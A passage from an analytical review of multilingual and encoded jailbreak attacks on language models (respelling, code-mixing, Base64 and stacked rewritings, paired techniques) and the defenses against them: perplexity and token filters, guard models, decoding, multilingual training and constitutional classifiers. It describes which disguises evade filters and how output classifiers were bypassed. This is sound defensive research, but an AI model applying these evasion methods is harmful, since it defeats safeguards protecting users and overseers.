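| Llama-3-8B | 6% | 34% | 63% | 95% |
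| Gemma (7B) | 24% | 65% | 55% | 65% |
| Mistral (7B) | 68% | 74% | 68% | 74% |

For the top two models, respelling added 26 and 29 points to the effect of code-mixing. For the bottom two, it lowered success by 10 and 6 points. With code-mixing alone, Gemma's replies were relevant 89% of the time and Mistral's 94%. The lower rates in the last column suggest that success fell because respelling greatly reduced these models' understanding of the request, which is the first factor in the product formula.

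The top two rows are not enough to tell whether the disguises compound, because Aswal and Jaiswal never tested the fourth combination, respelled English alone. If it would have succeeded 36% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, the two effects add up in percentage points. A lower figure would mean that they compound, and a higher one that they overlap. Multiplying odds instead gives a dividing line of 26%, so the two methods would disagree about any figure between 26% and 36%. For Llama, the dividing line is 35% in percentage points and 17% in odds.

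The English cell isn't quite a baseline either, because Aswal and Jaiswal had already turned each request into a hypothetical scenario. They measured the scenario's effect only with another disguise, a mixture of many languages in the style of Yoo and colleagues, where adding the scenario raised success by 11 to 16 points on all four models.

*Minionese* has a similar gap, because it changed the script only in requests that were also translated. Testing the script change alone for Hindi would require writing English words in Devanagari.

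Aswal and Jaiswal tested plain English and respelled requests with and without role-play templates, and found that the interaction was mostly negative. On GPT-4o-mini, all four templates lowered success for both kinds of request. Even the most effective template for respelled requests reduced success from 50% to 18%. On Llama, the AIM template raised success from 6% to 20% for plain English but lowered it from 63% to 21% for respelled requests, an interaction of −56 points (a 42-point drop minus a 14-point gain). The other three templates reduced Llama's success rate for respelled requests to 2% or less.

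These models had probably learned to recognize well-known templates, so adding one to a disguised request made the attack easier to detect. The AIM template had worked on 72% of English requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo in Deng and colleagues' study, but it worked on almost none of those to GPT-4o-mini. With a template, however, Gemma and Mistral gave harmful answers 79% to 99% of the time in every version, so a disguise could add little.

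Romanization also made jailbreaks around harmless tasks less successful in the benchmark by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri. The success rate was 76% in native script, 42% in Latin letters, and 49% when the two scripts alternated line by line. The comparison doesn't include a version without a jailbreak, so an interaction again can't be calculated.

### Stacked encodings

Wei and colleagues tested four versions of the Base64 attack, with neither side encoded, only the request, only the reply, or both. GPT-4 answered 1, 3, 2 and 11 of the 32 requests, in that order. Adding the separate effects predicts 4 answers when both sides are encoded, and multiplying the odds predicts between 5 and 6, so 11 is a sign of compounding. Claude v1.3 answered 0, 0, 1 and 12, which is a stronger sign because encoding only one side had almost no effect.

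With only 32 requests, the interaction for GPT-4 is barely distinguishable from chance, while the one for Claude is clearer. Both interactions are between the form of the question and the form of the answer, with the same encoding used for each, so they provide little evidence about the effect of putting two disguises on the same text.

Wei and colleagues also built larger combinations. One joined the Base64 attack to two instructions: a required cheerful opening and a ban on the usual language of refusal. These are the success rates, with the prediction from adding the separate effects:

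| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3% | 0% |
| Required opening | 22% | 0% |
| Ban on refusal language | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| All three | 56% | 66% |
| Predicted by adding | 75% | 53% |

The combination succeeded more often than any of its three parts on both models, which led Wei and colleagues to conclude that combinations of simple attacks may be the hardest to defend against. On GPT-4, however, its success rate was lower than the sum of the three parts' rates, and slightly lower than the 61% expected from trying each attack separately if their successes were independent. On Claude it was higher than both predictions. There are no results for pairs, so the extra success on Claude could come from combining any two of the parts or all three.

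Further layers had mixed effects. Adding a restriction on writing style raised the success rate to 69% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude. Adding a website format and more formatting rules then raised GPT-4's rate to 94% but lowered Claude's to 81%. On a larger set of 317 requests, that last step raised GPT-4's rate from 86% to 93% and lowered Claude's from 89% to 87%. None of the combinations worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which couldn't read Base64.

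One attack in the same study came close to combining an encoding with a language. Wei and colleagues asked the models to invent their own disguises, and GPT-4 suggested Spanish with digits in place of some letters. The attack built on disguises like this succeeded on 22% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 9% for English written with digits. Wei and colleagues tested 32 requests and gave no figure for plain Spanish, so the result is only suggestive.

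Huang (2024), in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, stacked encodings on a larger scale. He collected 20 reversible ways of rewriting text, including Base64, Morse code, letter shifts and reversed words, and had a program apply several in a random sequence. The prompt explained the steps to the model with a harmless example. He tested five Claude and GPT-4o models on 320 requests from HarmBench.

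A single random composition had a low success rate. When the program tried up to 25 compositions per request and counted any success, the rate was 83.8% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and between 87% and 92% against the other four models. If the tries were independent and the requests equally hard, 83.8% would require a success rate of only 7% per try:

1 − (1 − 0.07)²⁵ ≈ 0.84

Some requests are surely harder than others, as they were in Deng and colleagues' study. The average success rate per try must therefore be somewhat higher than 7%, because extra tries are wasted on requests that have already succeeded or that almost never will.

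Huang also tried each of the 20 rewritings alone and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. The success rate was comparable to that of the 25 compositions. He concludes that a random composition is, on average, about as effective as a single rewriting. Combining rewritings still helps an attacker because it supplies thousands of new variants to try.

For all five models, the 20 rewritings together did much better than the best one alone. Huang takes this as evidence that the rewritings exploit different weaknesses. But a single weakness could produce the same result if each rewriting produced somewhat different text and success depended partly on luck. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing 20 different rewritings with 20 variations on the same one.

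Huang illustrates the method with an example that first translates English into German, but none of the 20 rewritings he tested is a translation. His results therefore don't cover encoded text in another language.

*Structured Semantic Cloaking for Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* (Sun, Lam and colleagues, 2026) found that removing layered disguises from a larger attack had little effect on its success rate on most models.

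### Every pair of twelve techniques

*Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic test of combinations. It applied every ordered pair of 12 techniques, including translation, encryption and adding stray symbols, to the 520 AdvBench requests. The targets were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model. A reply counted as a success only if one classifier labelled it unsafe and another labelled it as doing what the original request asked.

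Most techniques were weak alone. Translation succeeded on 24% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but on 4% to 6% of requests to DeepSeek and GPT-4 Turbo. Encryption succeeded on 18% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 4% to DeepSeek and less than 1% to GPT-4 Turbo. Stray symbols almost never worked. Only a fictional scenario was effective alone, succeeding on 47% to 70% of requests.

A pair passed the test if both changes were still present in the final prompt and the pair did better than either technique alone. Depending on the model, 5% to 14% of the 132 pairs passed, and none passed on all three models. Combinations that looked strong often succeeded because of the fictional scenario. Adding a scenario to a weaker technique improved on that technique, but the pair usually did worse than the scenario alone.

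Many pairs failed before they reached the target because one change erased the other. Prompts that began with stray symbols usually lost them in the next step, and paraphrasing removed encryption. This happened partly because a language model made each change and may have tidied up or decoded the text it received. A program that applied Base64 to a finished translation would leave both changes intact. Bugnot and colleagues also left out the half of the pairs in which both changes survived least often. Among the pairs they could properly compare, the share that passed was therefore about twice as high, roughly 10% to 28%.

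Their test also differs from a test for compounding. In the invented case at the start of this section, a pair that reached 21% would pass because it beats two techniques that each reach 20%, even though adding their effects would give 35%. A pair of strong techniques could fail because there was little room for improvement. The researchers also calculated each pair's success only on prompts where both changes had survived, but used all 520 requests for the single techniques. If the surviving prompts were easier or harder than average, the comparison is skewed.

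The study is also limited as evidence about encodings and languages, because its translation step chose a language at random for each prompt. One figure therefore covers both easy and hard languages.

No study published in 2026 or earlier appears to have tested every combination of several encodings and several languages and reported each result. The nearest substitute is Atil and colleagues' work with logic prompts. Swahili made the logic attack far more effective on Claude Sonnet 4, while Telugu made it much less effective on the smaller Llama model. The results for each disguise alone would not have predicted either effect.

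## Filters and training that cover disguised and multilingual text

A request to a chatbot can pass through several defenses. A filter that takes little compute may check the form of the text, a guard model may classify its meaning (sometimes after a program has decoded it), and the main model may refuse. Another classifier may then check the reply. Any of these defenses can stop a disguised request, but can also block a harmless one.

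### Filters that check only the form of the text

The cheapest filters measure how unusual a text is and ignore what it means. One common measure is perplexity. A small language model gives each token a probability p based on the tokens before it, and

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

A perplexity of 50 means the text was about as hard to predict as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. The filter blocks any text whose perplexity is above a set limit.

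Aswal and Jaiswal used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of their harmful prompts, and of harmless prompts that a model had rewritten in the same styles:

| Form | Harmful | Harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original request | 57 | 74 |
| English scenario | 23 | 26 |
| Code-mixed and respelled | 420 | 440 |

Disguising a prompt raises its perplexity enormously, while whether the prompt is harmful makes little difference. A perplexity limit low enough to block most disguised harmful prompts would therefore also block most harmless prompts written in the same style, which many people use when writing to friends.

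*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses the average number of characters per token to detect encoded text. Encoded text breaks into many short tokens because its strings are rare in ordinary writing. For example, a 613-character passage from a speech takes 128 tokens in English and 294 after a letter shift, so the average falls from 4.8 characters per token to 2.1. The check adds almost no computation because the software has to tokenize the text anyway.

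Researchers encoded about 20,000 English prompts in five ways, including Base64 and reversed text. A single cutoff for each tokenizer, between 2.7 and 2.9 characters per token, separated encoded prompts from ordinary ones with over 99% accuracy. This method worked on passages as short as three tokens, so a filter can also slide a short window along a prompt to find encoded text inside plain text.

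That accuracy is less impressive for a service where nearly all the traffic is harmless. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6% for four of the five encodings. The identical results suggest that the errors came from the plain English prompts, which all the comparisons share. If so, the filter wrongly flags about 0.8% of them.

The characters-per-token filter confuses scripts such as Chinese and Arabic with encodings, because they also have few characters per token. To distinguish them, Zychlinski and Kainan add GPT-2's tokenizer, which often splits a single Chinese character into several tokens. Converting those tokens back to text one at a time gives more characters than the original had, which identifies the script. They exclude encoded text in these scripts, such as reversed Chinese, because they know of little evidence that such attacks work.

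The second tokenizer doesn't help with languages written in Latin letters. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, romanized Hindi takes about 1.7 times as many tokens as the same content in English. If the two versions have about the same number of characters, and English averages 4.8 characters per token, romanized Hindi averages about 2.8. The filter's limit for that tokenizer is 2.92, so it might block a lot of ordinary conversation in romanized Hindi. This is a rough estimate, not a test result. The filter can also miss light respelling, because changing four or five tokens in a long prompt hardly changes the average.

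### Guard models outside standard English

A guard model classifies a request by its meaning, so it doesn't have to treat unusual text as harmful, but it does have to understand the text. OpenAI's moderation service flagged about 61% of Aswal and Jaiswal's harmful English prompts but only 34 of the 460 disguised ones (7.39%). The disguised prompts were both code-mixed and respelled, so the comparison doesn't show which change lowered the rate more.

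Yang, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity*, ran an early test of four open guards. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

These are the scores on Deng and colleagues' harmful requests and on code-switched versions made with Yoo and colleagues' method:

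| Guard | English | Other languages | Code-switched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aegis-Defensive | 94 | 84 | 86 |
| MD-Judge | 92 | 37 | 50 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 75 | 63 | 63 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80 | 77 | 75 |

All these requests are harmful, so precision is always 100% and an F1 of 75 means the guard caught 60% of them. The paper's claim that code-switching significantly reduces performance is true in comparison with English. Compared with the other languages on their own, however, mixing made little difference to the two Llama Guards and made the requests easier for the other two to detect. The English words in the mixture may have helped.

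Adding a jailbreak prompt in English helped some guards even more. MD-Judge's score on requests in other languages rose from 37 to nearly 100 when the English prompt came first. With a different jailbreak prompt, in the same language as the request, the score was 13. Adding a second technique can therefore make a disguised request easier to detect if the guard recognizes that technique. Similarly, well-known templates made respelled requests less successful against Llama and GPT-4o-mini.

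The guard Aegis-Defensive wrongly flagged many harmless prompts in Bengali and Swahili. On ToxicChat, a translated dataset that includes harmless prompts, its F1 fell from 64 in English to 23 in these two languages. Yet on XSafety, which contains only harmful prompts, it scored higher in other languages (73) than in English (68). A guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score on XSafety, so high detection rates in rare languages don't show that a guard can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones unless it is also tested on harmless text.

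Newer guards cover far more languages. Ant Group's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) presents four guards, with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and tests them in 133 languages. All four reached an F1 of at least 94% on the team's own tests, and the largest reached 91% on requests adapted from five public datasets. The guards got these scores in a mode where they write out their reasoning. A faster mode takes about 50 milliseconds.

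These guards look for threats to AI agents, such as injected instructions, data theft and dangerous commands, and the main tests exclude subjects like violence and drugs. The scores combine all the languages, so they could hide poor results in some of them. The test of user requests contains roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. If precision and recall were both 94%, the guard would wrongly flag about 5% of the harmless requests. That rate would be far too high for a public chatbot, although ordinary messages are probably easier to classify than these test cases.

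### Decoding the request before screening it

Another approach is to decode the request first and then give the result to an ordinary guard. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DecipherGuard*, put three decoders in front of Llama Guard. One handles Base64, another undoes letter shifts, and the third detects other languages, such as Zulu, and sends the text to Google Translate. They also fine-tuned 0.05% of the guard's parameters to recognize jailbreak templates. They tested the system against ten attacks, some of which were disguises and some templates:

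| System | Harmful prompts blocked |
| --- | --- |
| Llama Guard | 57.7% |
| With decoders | 76.2% |
| With fine-tuning | 91.7% |
| With both | 92.1% |

The decoders add 19 points to the original guard but less than half a point to the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned guard may have learned to flag the encoded form itself, in which case it would also block harmless encoded text.

The false-alarm rate for the full system is unclear. Yang, Fu and colleagues use a geometric mean to combine the block rate and the false-alarm rate into one score. For the fine-tuned guard, the score implies that it flagged about 0.9% of safe prompts, compared with about 0.1% for the original guard. For the full system, they report a score of 96.4% and a block rate of 92.1%, but with that block rate the score could be at most 96.0%, even with no false alarms. At least one of the figures must be wrong or come from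 a different set of prompts.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the approach more severely in *Blind, Not Weak*. Their system has the main model restate the request in plain language, without answering it, and gives the restatement to the guard. If the guard passes it, the main model answers the original request. They used five guards and two small models that accept text and images. Of the 11 attacks they tried, five disguised the request as text such as Base64, formal logic or program code, and six put it in an image. They counted a request as successfully attacked if any of the 11 attacks worked, so the success rate measures coverage across the attacks.

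| Defense | Success against Qwen2.5-VL | Success against InternVL3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89% | 94% |
| Best guard alone | 66% | 82% |
| Best guard with decoding | 68% | 70% |

Decoding defeated most of the 11 attacks individually, but an attacker who can choose among them needs only one that still works. Even without decoding, a single attack succeeded 17% to 20% of the time on average, about a quarter of the coverage figure. Reporting only the average makes a defense look much stronger than it would be against a persistent attacker.

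Hiding requests in program code was the main attack that still worked. Guards blocked 97% of the harmful requests in plain text and 43% of the same requests inside code. After decoding, they blocked 18% to 27%, because the decoded restatement left out what made the request recognizably harmful. Llama Guard 3 was the exception and blocked 94% with or without the code. But the code also raised the share of harmless requests it flagged from 10% to 61%, so it was partly reacting to the format.

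Screening both the restatement and the undecoded text worked better, cutting the coverage figure to between 43% and 69%. It also raised wrongful refusals with every guard and both models, to 83–91% for most guards. No configuration in the main experiment kept both attack success at or below 40% and wrongful refusals below 70%.

Those refusal rates come from harmless requests chosen because they look harmful, and Qwen refused about 26% of them without any guard. Rates on ordinary messages would be far lower. For text requests, decoding reduced wrongful refusals by one guard, WildGuard, from 79% to 68%. The two main models have only 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a stronger model would probably restate requests more accurately.

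### Undoing several layers in the right order

Layered disguises are harder to decode because the decoder has to remove the last layer first. If someone translates a sentence into Zulu and then encodes it in Base64, a language detector finds no language until a decoder has removed the Base64.

The order in which someone translates and disguises a text is partly predictable. Translation comes before encoding, because nobody can translate a sentence once it is encoded, and any change of script usually comes in between. A decoder can therefore remove the encodings, restore the script and then translate. The order of the encodings themselves is harder to predict. If someone applies a letter shift to a Base64 string, the result still looks like Base64, but decoding it as Base64 gives meaningless characters.

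Trying every order quickly becomes expensive. With the 20 rewritings that Huang collected, there are 20³ = 8,000 possible sequences of three, even before counting the different letter shifts. False alarms add up too. If each decoded version of a harmless message had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering the guard, 100 versions would give it a chance of almost 10%:

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

A decoder could discard decoded versions that are still gibberish, perhaps by counting characters per token. This works well for English, but text in a low-resource language can still look encoded after the decoder has removed every encoding, which makes it harder to tell when to stop decoding.

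Asking the main model to decode the request avoids some of this guesswork. If the model can read the layers, it can in principle write out the result, and if it can't read them, the attack fails anyway. But the model may decode the request incorrectly. GPT-4 sometimes turned an enciphered sentence into a more probable one, and a guard screening that version could approve something quite different from what the main model then answers.

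### Training the main model in several languages

Developers can also train the main model itself to refuse harmful requests in more kinds of text. Shen and colleagues tried training on translated safety examples, but a gap between languages remained. Aswal and Jaiswal's repair training covered only respelled, code-mixed prompts.

In *MULBERE*, Dunca, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried adversarial training on a model's activations. For each harmful request, an algorithm searches for changes to the activations at four layers that push the model toward a harmful answer. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that it refuses despite those changes. Since the method doesn't depend on particular wordings, it might protect against unfamiliar forms of a request.

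They trained Llama 2 in six languages, one after another, with some ordinary chat training after each so that the model stayed useful. They left out Mandarin, Greek and Vietnamese to test whether the protection spread. The table shows success rates for plain harmful requests, using the version whose chat examples were all in English:

| Language | Original model | Trained in English only | Trained in six languages |
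| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 4.7% | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| Spanish | 4.5% | 6.1% | 2.8% |
| Mandarin (left out) | 5.5% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Greek (left out) | 5.9% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Vietnamese (left out) | 5.8% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Arabic | 4.5% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Swahili | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Training in six languages cut the average rate across all nine by 75%, and the rate also fell in the three languages left out of training. English-only training raised the rate in English, Spanish and Mandarin. Dunca and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to spot only a narrow set of English attacks.

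Only 100 requests were sampled per language, so a rate of 5% means about five requests, and the differences are small in absolute terms. The judge also wasn't accurate in Swahili or Amharic, so the study can't show whether training helped in the languages with the least text. The model's accuracy on exam questions stayed about the same or rose slightly, but that doesn't show whether it had begun refusing harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

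### Classifiers trained on combined disguises

Anthropic applied the same idea to guard classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a written list of what the classifiers should block and allow, which covered chemical weapons in the version meant for deployment. A language model used the list to generate harmful and harmless examples. The team then translated and paraphrased the examples and added known jailbreak techniques, separately and in combination. The training data therefore included at least some layered disguises, which ordinary safety training mostly lacks.

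One classifier screens the request and another screens the reply. The output classifier helps against disguised requests because an attacker usually wants a readable answer, which it can check without decoding the request. After each new token, it estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful, and the software stops the reply if the estimate passes a limit. Users therefore don't have to wait for a check on the finished text.

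An attacker can respond by asking the model to encode its reply, so Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code that would make the reply unreadable without the request. Encoding the answer can also make it worse, although Zhu and colleagues found that this loss shrinks as models improve.

In the first test, 405 people were invited to find a single method that would get answers to ten dangerous questions, for up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype they tested refused far too many harmless requests. A later version blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. These results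 cover many kinds of jailbreak, so they don't show how much the translated and combined examples contributed.

### Reading the reply together with the request

Further testing exposed a weakness in screening the reply on its own. Some attackers got the model to use innocent names for chemicals, so that the reply looked harmless to anyone who hadn't seen the request. Others scattered a request in pieces through a long document and had the model put it back together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, note that replies in Base64 are less of a problem, since a classifier can understand them without the request. Two of the attacks that scattered the request and disguised the reply also made the model less capable, with Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions falling from 74% to 32% under one and to 49% under the other.

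Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with one that checks the request and then keeps checking the reply in light of it. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts on this system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the old one. At the old rate they would have found about 4, so the improvement could be luck. Another version uses less compute because it sends only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. Testers found 5 serious weaknesses in this version and would have found about 11 at the old rate, so a real improvement is more likely. Experts working outside the reward program broke this version with automated tools and a lot of effort.

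The final system adds linear probes on the main model's own activations, averaged over recent tokens:

score = average over the last M tokens of (w · activation + b)

Here w and b are numbers learned in training. The probes need very little extra computation because the main model computes the activations anyway. They could be especially useful against encoded requests, because a probe can use the result if the main model has decoded the request. This only works if the harm signal resembles the one in the probe's training data, and Aswal and Jaiswal's English probe failed on respelled text in some layers.

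The system costs about a fortieth as much to run as the first combined classifier and flags 0.05% of real traffic. In 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. But the plain-text attack in Zhu and colleagues' study later got past Anthropic's deployed classifier most of the time.

A low overall flag rate can still be a serious problem for one group of users. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked on the model by about 85% to reduce false positives. Speakers of a less common language could have the same problem as biologists. If a language accounts for 1% of traffic, an overall flag rate of 0.05% is compatible with a rate of up to 5% in that language.

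### What developers report by language

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. These are the results for single requests, first through the API, the direct connection that developers use, and then on the Claude.ai website, where a system prompt gives the model extra instructions:

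| Model | Safe replies to harmful requests, API | Claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, API | Claude.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.7% | 99.5% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.3% | 98.5% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 99.2% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.9% | 99.5% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The figures combine all seven languages, so they don't show differences between them. Fable 5.1 gave unsafe replies to 5.3% of harmful requests through the API. If each language had the same number of requests, that could mean about 5% in every language, or 37% in one and none in the others. Such an extreme split is very unlikely, but there could be a moderate gap. The grading was also deliberately strict, and many of the replies marked unsafe discouraged the user but gave too much detail.

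The pooled refusal rates are more informative. The rate through the API was 0%, so Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless test requests in any of the seven languages. On Claude.ai, the rate in any one language could be at most 2.4%, again assuming equal numbers of requests per language. But none of the seven is nearly as scarce online as Zulu or Yoruba, the languages with the worst failures. The card is also one release old, since Anthropic announced the next models in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

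OpenAI also compares its own models overall, saying in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. For Gemini, an outside evaluation from January, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), ranks models on multilingual safety separately from their resistance to jailbreaks. Gemini 3 Pro is now an old model, but a separate ranking at least keeps good English results from hiding poor ones in other languages. Good English results can also hide wrongful refusals, which roughly doubled in Korean for some of the models that Lee and colleagues tested.
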